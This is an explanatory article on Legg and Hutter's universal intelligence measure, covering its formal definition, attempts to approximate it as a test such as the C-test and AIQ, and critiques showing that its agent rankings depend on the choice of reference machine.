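# Criticisms of Shane Legg's universal intelligence definition, and the replies

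## What did Legg and Hutter define?

Universal intelligence is a mathematical definition of intelligence by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It assigns a single number to anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a dog or a chess program. The number is the system's expected reward across all the environments a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting for more than complex ones. Legg and Hutter published short descriptions in 2005 and 2006, then set out the full argument in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they also answered objections they had met at conferences. The definition is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls the number the Legg–Hutter score and uses it to formalize its account of superhuman AI. The paper is by a group of mostly Google DeepMind researchers that includes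 both Legg and Hutter.

### The informal definition

Legg and Hutter based their formula on an informal definition of intelligence. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and looked for common features. The definitions usually described intelligence as a property of an individual interacting with something outside itself. They linked it to success or profit, which presupposes a goal, and to adapting to different goals and surroundings. Legg and Hutter combined these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever receives those actions and sends information back.

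*Universal Intelligence* bases the same sentence on ten expert definitions, such as W. F. Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience". Legg and Hutter picked these ten because they saw a similar perspective in them, so the ten agree partly because of how they were chosen. They also discuss definitions that fit less neatly, such as a statement signed by 52 experts that lists reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. They answer that intelligence is the effect of such capacities rather than the possession of any particular set of them, which already commits them to judging an agent by its results. An agent that lacked one of these capacities would do worse in some environments, and an agent might also succeed through capacities that humans lack.

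Legg and Hutter do not claim that their one-sentence definition is the only correct one, since they think it is hard to argue that any definition is objectively correct. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, similarly follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in holding that a definition of a vague everyday concept can only be more or less satisfactory for science. But Chen lists reward maximisation as just one of six candidates and prefers a definition based on prediction.

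### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter turned the sentence into mathematics using the setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent then takes an action, and the cycle repeats, producing a history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂… of observations, rewards and actions. The agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action for every history. The environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.

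Their first example is a guessing game. In each round someone tosses two coins, and the agent guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A right guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With fair coins, the guess "1" is right half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, so an agent that always guesses 1 does best. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count of the results can discover this and change its guess.

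Legg and Hutter use a reward signal to give agents goals. A goal built into the agent would limit it to that one goal, and explaining the goal in words would require language, which even a clever dog lacks. Animal trainers avoid this problem by using food as a reward. Similarly, every agent in the definition has the fixed aim of collecting reward, and the environment determines what earns it. Specifying an environment is therefore enough to specify a test completely.

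There remains the question of how to add up rewards over time. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another spends 80 cycles exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first leads by 90 to 36. After 1,000 cycles the second leads by 936 to 900. Which of them is better depends on how much later rewards count. The usual remedy is to discount, that is, to multiply the reward i steps ahead by γ^i for some γ below 1. But γ then sets a horizon: at γ = 0.95 an agent plans only about 20 cycles ahead, and for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter wanted one definition, without a dial for the user to turn. They therefore admitted only environments whose rewards never total more than 1. The value of agent π in environment μ is then simply the expected total reward:

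V(μ,π) = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

The coin game as described breaks this condition because it can give a reward of 1 in every round forever. It would meet the condition if the reward in round k shrank to 2^(−k). Legg and Hutter use shrinking rewards like this in their playground example, where an agent at the foot of a slide can rest or climb. Resting in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives nothing at once, but sliding down in cycle k gives 2^(−k). The shrinking rewards build a preference for early reward into the environment, but an agent still gains by planning ahead. An agent that looks only one step ahead always rests and earns 1/16 in total, while one that climbs at every opportunity earns 1/3.

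Legg and Hutter represent the "wide range of environments" as a class, E, that contains every computable environment with bounded total reward. An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities. It can still be random, like a fair coin, whose next toss cannot be predicted even though a program can calculate the probability of heads. Without the computability requirement, E would include environments with no finite description, which no computer could use as a test, and most environments in E would have little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter add that no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense, so the requirement need not exclude the real world.

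### Why simpler environments weigh more

E has infinitely many members, so no average can give all of them the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to the simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Intelligence tests routinely rely on this principle. Almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, from the rule 2k. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next value is 58. Testers mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

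Following Occam's razor can end badly in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". In the first twelve rounds, answering "yes" wins the note, so any sensible player says "yes" in the thirteenth, when the questioner shoots whoever gives that answer. A player who had missed the pattern might survive. The sensible player still made the more intelligent choice given the information available, and a measure of intelligence should reward such choices on average. It does so if it gives simple environments more weight.

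Legg and Hutter weight each environment by its complexity as a whole, with simpler environments counting more, because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about how the environment works. Complexity is different from difficulty. An intricate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does is complex but trivially easy.

They measure complexity by program length. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer U, which they call the reference machine:

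K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long string of coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. To apply K to environments, Legg and Hutter list all the computable ones in a standard order and take the complexity of each environment's number in the list. Each environment μ gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so every additional bit of complexity halves the weight.

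These weights never add up to more than 1, because no program the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another. Bédard (2025) gives the short proof in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. It treats each program as the first binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, so a program of n bits corresponds to an interval of length 2^(−n), which contains all the numbers that start with those digits. No two intervals overlap, so their lengths total at most 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call any weighting a universal prior if it gives every environment in the class a positive weight and the weights sum to at most 1. The weighting by 2^(−K) is the typical case.

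### The score

The Legg–Hutter score of an agent is its value in each environment, multiplied by the weight of that environment and summed over the whole class:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π), summed over all μ in E

The weights sum to at most 1 and the value in each environment is at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1. An invented example with only three environments shows how the sum behaves.

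| Complexity | Weight | Generalist earns | Adds to score | Specialist earns | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0125 |
| 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0 | 0 | 1 | about 0.001 |
| Score | | | 0.3 | | about 0.038 |

The specialist performs perfectly in the most complex environment, where the generalist fails completely, but this adds less than a thousandth of a point to the specialist's score. An agent would need perfect results in about 307 different ten-bit environments to match the generalist's score from two simple ones.

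Legg and Hutter apply their definition to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level. Its value in the chess environment is very high, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little reward elsewhere because it can only play chess. They conclude that its score would be very low, below that of a crude learner. This learner keeps a table of which action followed which observation and records the rewards. It takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Extending the learner's memory, and then letting it plan two steps ahead, should raise its score.

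Nobody has calculated these scores. The rankings rest on arguments about the rough size of the sum, and Legg and Hutter concede that for more complex agents it is usually difficult to prove which of two scores higher. They also suggest that a person's score might not be that high compared with some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. That would be odd for a measure drawn from definitions of human intelligence, but it follows from averaging over all computable environments, most of which look nothing like the human one.

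### AIXI and the choice of machine

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described several years before the score existed, is at the top of the scale. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) lists its ingredients. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, with simpler ones more probable in advance. After each observation it revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so environments that predicted something else become less probable. Before each action it works through the possible futures, weights them by the current probabilities, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

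No agent can have a higher Legg–Hutter score than AIXI if both are scored with the same reference machine. As Genewein and colleagues explain, this means that no agent earns more on the weighted average across environments, though another agent may earn more in a particular environment. The result holds almost by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived the score from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that the score measures intelligence.

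The proviso about the reference machine matters because there are infinitely many universal computers, and the shortest program for a given object differs from one to another. The invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two universal machines U and U′ there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_U′(x)| ≤ c

This holds because each machine can simulate the other. A short Lisp program can run on a system that only has Python if a Lisp interpreter is put in front of it, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program. Hutter (2007) notes in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that many regard this theorem as the birth of the field, since it makes complexity nearly independent of the machine.

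The invariance theorem is less reassuring here the larger its constant c is. A difference of c bits in complexity can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^c, so ten bits can change it about a thousandfold. Legg and Hutter expect c to be small for reasonable machines, but the theorem sets no limit on it, and *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that in practice it can be arbitrarily large. The theorem also applies only to Kolmogorov complexity, K. Leike and Hutter point out that no counterpart is known for AIXI, and they prove that changing the machine can reverse the ranking of agents. The dependence on a reference machine is one of three features of the definition that critics attack.

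K is also incomputable. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for its output, one would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which. Computable functions can approximate K from above, but none can compute it (*A Geometric Coding Theorem*, 2026). The score is therefore incomputable too. So is AIXI, a problem that Genewein and colleagues call "the big crux".

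The last part of the formula that critics target is the symbol π, which stands for a rule that connects inputs to outputs. The formula includes nothing else about the agent, such as its body, running time, memory limit or inner workings, so a gigantic look-up table and an elegant algorithm get the same score if they always act alike. Legg and Hutter chose this deliberately and describe their approach as "unabashedly functional".

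## If the score cannot be computed, can it be tested for?

Calculating a Legg–Hutter score requires summing over infinitely many environments, and the value in each one is itself a sum of rewards over infinitely many cycles. The weight of each environment depends on K, which is incomputable because some programs never halt. Such programs also make testing difficult, because an environment may stop responding in the middle of a game and the tester cannot tell whether it has hung or is just slow.

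The sums are easier to approximate than the weights. An agent's value in any environment lies between 0 and 1, so leaving out some environments lowers the score by at most their combined weight. A computer can approximate the weights by running all programs side by side. As it finds shorter descriptions of an environment, its estimate of that environment's weight rises towards the true value. But at any point, a program that is still running may turn out to give a shorter description, so nobody knows how far off the estimate is.

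### The 2007 reply

Legg and Hutter accept that the score is incomputable, but reply that they have offered a definition of intelligence, not a practical test. They compare it with the definition of randomness. An infinite sequence of digits is called Martin-Löf random if it has no significant regularity, or equivalently, if no program can compress it much. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a set of statistical tests. A sequence that passes them all may still have a pattern the tests didn't detect.

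If a random sequence were defined as one that passes a particular set of tests, an opponent could construct a sequence that follows a regular pattern but still counts as random. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should define the concept as strongly and cleanly as possible and then look for better tests. They see the same danger in IQ tests, since a program built only to answer common IQ questions might get a respectable score and be nearly useless at anything else.

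The comparison supports the claim that a good definition can be incomputable. It is less apt in another respect. An infinite sequence is random if there is some constant c such that, for every n,

K(first n digits) ≥ n − c

By the invariance theorem, changing the reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. The constant c may need to be larger, but some c still works, so the same sequences count as random on every machine and all tests of randomness have the same target. In the Legg–Hutter score, the extra bits multiply the weights by different factors for different environments, and no single constant can correct for the change. Legg and Hutter concede that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the machine. Anyone building a test of intelligence must therefore choose a machine first, and more accurate testing on that machine is no evidence that the choice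 was right.

### An earlier test, and a computable substitute for K

A test based on these ideas existed before the definition did. In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and N. Minaya-Collado published the C-test, a set of letter sequences to continue, much like those in IQ tests. One of them is a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The next letter is g, because two sequences alternate: a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g. Every item had a computed complexity (12 for this one), and the designers chose sequences with no rival explanation of similar complexity. People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on a standard IQ test.

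The C-test replaces K with a measure devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which charges a program for its running time as well as its length:

Kt(x) = min { length of p + log(running time of p) : U(p) = x }

With logarithms to base 2, every doubling of the running time adds one bit to a program's total. Once a tester has found a program for x with a total of 20 bits, any program with a lower total must be shorter than 20 bits and finish within 2^20 steps, so the search is finite. Legg and Hutter suggested Kt as one way to turn their own definition into a test. Kt also seems reasonable in itself, since few people would call a very short program simple if it took an enormous time to run. Legg and Hutter objected to the C-test because the test-taker only watches a sequence and predicts it, and never has to explore or plan.

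### Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's critique

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, set out to build the missing interactive test. They agree with Legg that intelligence is performance across many environments, but argue that a test needs more than a sample of environments, a limit on the length of each interaction and a computable substitute for K.

One problem is that very simple environments get most of the weight. If a tester draws environments with probability 2^(−K), where K is an environment's complexity in bits, the same few come up again and again. By one estimate, the sixteen or so environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have about 95% of the weight. An agent that mastered everything up to 20 bits and failed at everything beyond would typically outscore one that did reasonably well everywhere, and a genius who was bad at simple things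 would score badly.

The 95% figure is an illustration. It fits a machine on which half the weight falls on one-bit environments, a quarter on two-bit ones, and so on. Most programming languages can't describe any environment in so few bits. But on every machine the weights have a finite sum, so a finite number of environments makes up nearly all of the score.

Giving complex environments more weight would only partly help, because a complex environment can look simple to the agent in it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe one with two possible actions, where only one sequence of n actions leads to the complex part. An agent acting at random has a one in 2^n chance of finding that sequence, and otherwise sees only simple patterns.

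A tester also learns nothing from many environments. For example, an environment that always returns the same observation and reward is simple, so it has a large weight on many machines, but every agent earns the same reward in it. Such environments don't change how the definition ranks agents, because they add the same amount to every score, but they waste time in a test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore allow only reward-sensitive environments, in which, at every point, at least two sequences of actions over the next n steps lead to different total rewards. An agent may make an irreversible mistake, but its actions can always still affect its reward. Draughts doesn't qualify, because in some positions every move loses. It could qualify if losing in 45 moves earned more points than losing in 25.

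The cap of 1 on total reward also causes problems. Most of the reward tends to come early, which favours hasty agents. The average reward after n cycles is at most 1/n, so it shrinks towards zero as n grows. Since no reward is negative, even a random agent's total can keep growing. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replace the cap with rewards between −1 and 1 and require environments to be balanced, meaning that a random agent's expected reward is 0.

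In their example a robot faces three cells, each with a button. One cell holds a white ball, another holds a black ball, and the third is empty. Pressing the white ball's button earns 1, pressing the black ball's loses 1, and pressing the empty cell's earns nothing. The balls appear in four equally likely arrangements. The white ball is in the first cell in two of them, and the black ball is never in the first cell. A robot that always presses the first button averages 1/2, one that sticks to the second or the third averages −1/4, and one that presses at random averages 0. Any average above 0 is now better than chance, and the tester can compare games of different lengths.

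The definition also does not refer to physical time, so an agent that takes a year over every move can score as high as one that takes a second. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that this makes intelligent systems seem easier to build than they are, since an exhaustive search would be enough. They do not treat speed as part of intelligence in every case, and they offer versions of their test with and without a clock. (Whether the definition itself should include resource limits is a separate dispute.) With a clock, an agent could exploit the test by moving quickly at random until its average reward happened to be positive, then doing nothing until time ran out. To counter this, their timed version counts less of an agent's record the longer the agent stays idle.

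### A test that can stop at any time

These remedies come together in what Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call an anytime test, which a tester can interrupt at any moment and still get a score. It starts at complexity level 1 and allows the agent one microsecond in the first environment. They measure complexity with a version of Kt that adds the logarithm of the environment's slowest response to the length of its program, so slow environments count as complex. After each environment the time allowance grows by half, and the complexity level ξ changes with the average reward r that the agent has just earned:

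new ξ = ξ + ξr/2

A perfect reward of 1 raises the level by half, and a reward of −1 halves it. The test never repeats an environment, and the score is the average reward over all of them. The early rounds end before a person could press a button, so a person scores nothing in them, but the time allowance reaches a second after about 34 rounds. The score therefore depends heavily on speed if the test is stopped early, while a longer test gives slow agents time to show what they can do.

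The result is more an alternative to the Legg–Hutter score than an approximation of it. It gives complex environments more weight, and an agent's own successes help determine which environments count towards its average. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe would not see this as a defect, because they hold that a well-founded formal test also provides a definition. The tester still has to choose a reference machine. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had not yet run the test, so the scores they list for a random agent, a human and a superintelligence are only expectations.

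A higher complexity level also does not guarantee a harder task, as they acknowledge. Legg and Hutter had suggested that a problem is difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. An adaptive test based on that idea would track difficulty more closely, but the tester would first have to find the simplest good solution for every environment.

### AIQ

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stayed closer to the original formula. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ, avoids computing K at all. The tester builds a program by choosing each bit at random until the program is complete. A given program of ℓ bits then turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so short programs already appear more often and need no further weighting. The tester draws N programs, p₁ to p_N, runs the agent once in the environment that each one defines, and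 averages the total rewards V̂:

estimated Υ(π) = (1/N) × [V̂(p₁,π) + V̂(p₂,π) + … + V̂(p_N,π)]

If several programs define the same environment, each adds to its weight, and the shortest adds the most. The weights therefore differ somewhat from 2^(−K), and the tester never learns how complex any environment is. But not having to find the complexity saves a lot of computation. The C-test's designers had to run more than 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of a 15-symbol program.

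The environments are programs in BF, a language whose eight symbols move along a tape, change the numbers on it, read, write and loop. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments need not be deterministic. In every cycle the program receives the agent's past actions and writes a reward and an observation. Legg and Veness discard any program that exceeds 1,000 computation steps in a cycle, which removes programs that would never finish along with some that are only slow. About 90% of programs stay within the limit. One bit in each program determines whether the sign of its rewards is reversed, so a random agent has an AIQ of zero. They took this baseline from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe.

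Legg and Veness tried the test on six kinds of agent:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Uses Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation |
| Q(λ) | Uses a more general form of Q-learning |
| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate |
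| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

Legg and Veness used 10,000 sampled programs for every agent except MC-AIXI, which needs far more computing time. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order they had expected, from Random at the bottom of the table to MC-AIXI at the top. MC-AIXI also scored higher the more futures it simulated before each action.

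The learning agents all scored lower in shorter episodes. MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, while the others kept their order. MC-AIXI's model of the world seems slow to learn but eventually powerful, and initial attempts to make it score as well in short episodes failed.

Legg and Veness had to replace the cap on total reward with episodes of fixed length, because a tester has no practical way of knowing whether a random program respects the cap. The tester therefore has to choose a time horizon, which the definition was meant to avoid, and that choice affects which agent ranks first.

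The sampled environments were less trivial than the 95% figure might suggest. Almost 40% of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had twenty or more. Legg and Veness found programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting and many thirty-symbol programs incomprehensible. They did not think any experiment could prove a test of intelligence correct, but they had shown that an approximation could run on ordinary hardware and rank simple agents sensibly, even after small changes to the reference machine.

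### Humans against Q-learning

AIQ compared only programs, but Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave people and a Q-learning program the same test. The team, which included Hernández-Orallo, implemented a recent proposal for a general intelligence test and built an interface for human players. As Legg and Veness describe them, the environments had just 3, 6 or 9 states, with random transitions between them. The states that gave rewards or punishments changed along a fixed random path. The team estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, a file-compression program. The humans did no better than a simple form of Q-learning that keeps its estimates in a table.

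Insa-Cabrera and colleagues called the results highly informative and thought they raised questions about using a universal distribution of environments. But in a companion paper, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011) concluded from tests of Q-learning that a general, theory-based evaluation of AI algorithms was feasible.

Legg and Veness blamed the particular environments, suspecting that the simple random structure suited algorithms better than people. They also objected that the team had not sampled the environments from a universal machine, so the test departed significantly from the Legg–Hutter measure.

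The second objection is fair, so the experiment cannot show how humans would rank on the real score. The first is a weaker defence of the definition, because if people do badly wherever the patterns are unlike those of human life, they should also do badly in many of the environments the real score includes, as Legg and Hutter had suspected.

One response is to change the distribution of environments. A paper from the same 2011 conference, listed on the anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page, proposed a "Darwin-Wallace distribution" as a more realistic starting point for tests. In 2012, members of the project team ran experiments on competition and cooperation.

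### The score in 2026

Hutter and Legg still held to the definition in 2026 but no longer presented it as something to measure directly. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, note that some algorithms approximate the incomputable AIXI and improve with more computing power, but that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for even linear gains in intelligence.

For practical purposes, the group defines its terms by comparison with people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They fix the date because people become more capable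 as their tools improve. Without a fixed date, humans could in principle match an ASI at any task by building one and letting it do the work.

This is far from the 2007 aim of a measure that makes no reference to humans. Genewein and colleagues say their use of the score "is not literal". They use it to think about what happens as one judges systems on ever larger classes of tasks. Since the score forms a continuum, they see no need to say exactly where on it AGI or ASI begins. They also suggest anyone who finds the class of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of current and future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal.

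## Does the score depend on an arbitrary choice of computer?

The Legg–Hutter score adds up an agent's results over many environments. In 1997 Wolpert and Macready proved that all optimisation methods do equally well on average if every finite environment has the same weight. Critics such as Edmonds argued that this result, the No Free Lunch theorem, makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem does not apply because their score weights environments unequally. They left open whether a more general theorem might limit the scores of computable agents, but they knew of none.

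The reply is sound, but it means the ranking of agents depends on the weights. Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) drops the preference for simplicity. It uses finite-state machines as environments, which have a fixed number of internal states and respond to each action with an observation, a reward and a move to another state. If all machines of the same size get equal weight, and only those that never return to an earlier state are admitted, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

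For each machine that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, the proof considers another that is identical except that it gives 0 there. An agent reaches that state at most once, so it can't tell from past observations which of the two machines it faces. Hibbard concluded that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. Weighting by simplicity does this, but what counts as simple depends on the reference machine.

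### The same agents on a different machine

In the earlier example with three environments, the generalist scored 0.3 and the specialist about 0.038. Suppose the tester switches to a reference machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces the specialist's environment. All the old programs still work, but each needs three zeros in front.

| Old complexity | New complexity | New weight | Generalist earns | Adds to score | Specialist earns | Adds to score |
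|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.1 | about 0.003 |
| 3 bits | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.8 | 0.0125 | 0.1 | about 0.002 |
| 10 bits | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score | | | | about 0.04 | | about 0.50 |

The ranking has reversed, although both agents behave as before. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because no environment's complexity has changed by more than 9 bits. But a 9-bit drop in complexity multiplies the weight of the specialist's environment by 512, while the other two environments each lose seven-eighths of their weight.

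This machine follows Hibbard's method, which works for any environment. Putting more zeros in front of the old programs makes the combined weight of all the other environments as small as one likes. Every agent's score is then almost exactly half its value in the favoured environment. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue outscores the crude learner that Legg and Hutter ranked above it. Hibbard concluded that the definition needs a constraint on the reference machine.

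Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that rankings can change with the choice of machine, and suggested limiting the machine's complexity, for instance by counting its states and symbols. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and thought the ranking of simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine either, but they proved neither claim. Their 2007 paper also calls the measure objective because it depends on no subjective criteria, which is hard to reconcile with their concession.

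### The reply from AIQ

Legg and Veness discussed Hibbard's argument in 2011 and called the dependence on the machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure. They accepted that bad machines exist, but believed that a fairly simple and natural one would give sensible results. Even natural machines differ in which environments they give more weight. A machine like the programming language Lisp gives more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one like Prolog to environments built on logical rules. A more complex machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, which would make environments resembling the real world more likely. Such a machine would be much harder to develop, so they used the programming language BF for their AIQ test.

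They then varied the BF machine. They changed the number of symbols on its tape from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, enlarged the observations, and swapped the order in which programs write the observation and the reward. They also raised the limit on computing time. Larger tapes and observations slowed every agent's learning, but the results were otherwise much the same.

These checks show that small changes to BF do not alter the ranking, but they do not show whether it would hold in a language as different from BF as Lisp or Prolog. Legg and Veness acknowledged that they had only one data point. BF was the first and only machine they had tried, which they took as a hopeful sign that it was not especially favourable, and they called for tests on others.

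### Bad universal priors

Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 how badly the choice of machine can go wrong. Their setting differs from the 2007 definition in that it discounts later rewards on a fixed schedule and allows a wider class of environments, including some whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.

Their argument starts from how little it takes for a weighting to count as a universal prior. Take any universal prior, cut all its weights to 1% of their former size, and give the remaining 99% to a single environment. Every environment still has a positive weight and the total is still at most 1, so the result is again a universal prior. In symbols, let ξ be the mixture of all environments under the original prior, so that an agent's score is its value in ξ. Let ρ be any environment in the class. Then

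ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ, with q > 0, q′ ≥ 0 and q + q′ ≤ 1

is also a universal mixture.

Leike and Hutter use this freedom to build what they call a dogmatic prior. They pick any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions) and design an environment to enforce it. This environment behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first departure, every reward is 0. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies all the original weights by ε/2, where ε is a small number.

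With ε = 0.01, an AIXI built on this prior treats the trap as 100 times more probable than ξ. Departing from the policy brings no reward if the trap is real and at most 1 if it is not, so the expected reward is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. AIXI therefore follows the policy whenever it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so. It cannot learn its error from experience, because the trap and ξ make identical predictions for an agent that never departs from the policy. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, so an AIXI that follows it does worse than random guessing.

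Three results about the score follow:

- **Some AIXIs score close to the minimum (Corollary 13).** A computable policy can come as close as one likes to the lowest possible score, by memorising the early actions of an agent that minimises reward. With a small enough ε, a dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow that policy until discounting has made the remaining rewards negligible. This AIXI is the most intelligent agent by its own machine and nearly the least intelligent by the original one.
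- **AIXI can score close to zero on a rigged measure (Corollary 14).** Here the agent stays fixed and the measure changes. Leike and Hutter look up AIXI's first action and design an environment that pays 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other. If this environment has a weight of 0.99 and the original weights shrink to 1% of their size, AIXI scores at most 0.01. Any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.
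- **Any computable policy can score close to the maximum (Corollary 15).** A prior that is dogmatic about a policy makes AIXI imitate it, so the policy scores almost as well as AIXI does on that prior's own measure. One such policy is to do nothing.

The No Free Lunch problem can also return on a universal machine. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and only the first m steps count. Leike and Hutter describe a machine on which every program starts with m extra bits, one for each step. Each bit determines whether the machine swaps the agent's action at that step for the other one. Since all patterns of swaps are equally likely, the environment receives the same mix of actions whatever the agent does, and all agents get the same score.

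Only some of these results depend on the differences from the 2007 setting. The dogmatic prior needs the wider class of environments because its trap imitates ξ, which no program can compute exactly. The rigged measure doesn't need that class, because Hibbard's recipe can give a weight of 1/2 to a computable version of the same trap, with a total reward of at most 1. AIXI would then score almost nothing and its rivals at least 1/2. Hibbard had sketched a similar trap, based on a table of AIXI's possible behaviour over its first n steps.

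Leike and Hutter concluded that the score is highly subjective and that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence. Their examples are deliberately contrived, and they say that the machines behind the indifferent and dogmatic priors should count as unnatural. They have not shown that switching between two sensible machines would change the ranking of any two agents that people care about. But they have ruled out a general guarantee like the invariance theorem, so anyone who relies on the score has to justify their choice of machine.

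### Would training help?

Legg and Veness wrote in 2011 that AIXI would score highly on any reference machine if it could first train on samples from the test. Leike and Hutter give their agents no such training. The training should help AIXI on the rigged measure, since after meeting the trap repeatedly it would learn to start with a different action.

Training helps AIXI less if it has a dogmatic prior, because it would follow its policy during training too and learn nothing about the alternatives. For any fixed number of training steps, there is a dogmatic prior with ε small enough to keep AIXI on the policy throughout. The 2011 claim therefore also requires that the machine AIXI itself was built on be reasonable.

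Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, explores more than AIXI, and its average performance approaches the best possible whichever machine is chosen. But it has to take exploratory actions that it rates as very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. BayesExp also changes only the agent, so the score depends on the machine as much as before.

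### The search for a natural machine

One way to exclude perverse machines is to require that a candidate machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter calculated how long these programs are for their own examples. The machine on which all agents tie needs m extra bits to run ordinary programs, where m is the number of steps in the agent's lifetime, so it would clearly fail the test for a lifetime of a million steps.

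The dogmatic machine does much better, needing only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs when ε = 0.01. In the other direction, the translation has to describe the standard machine, the policy and ε. An elaborate policy would make this long, but "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe. The requirement therefore excludes complicated dogmas but may allow simple ones. Leike and Hutter's more basic objection is that someone still has to choose the standard machine.

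Markus Müller tried to avoid an arbitrary choice of computer. He considered how likely universal machines are to simulate one another, treating a simulation as more likely when the translation program is shorter. If moving from machine to machine with these probabilities settled into a stable pattern, the machines visited most often could be considered the natural ones, but no such pattern exists. Legg and Hutter had cited an early version of this work in 2007 as an attempt to make the weights objective, and had noted that no elegant solution had yet emerged.

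Another condition is symmetry, which means that every environment has the same weight as its mirror image, the same environment with good and bad rewards swapped. AIQ achieves this with the bit that reverses the sign of rewards. Leike and Hutter mention symmetric priors as a natural way to give a random agent a score of exactly 1/2. Symmetry also offsets the simplest traps, because an action that leads to bad rewards in one environment leads to good rewards in its mirror image.

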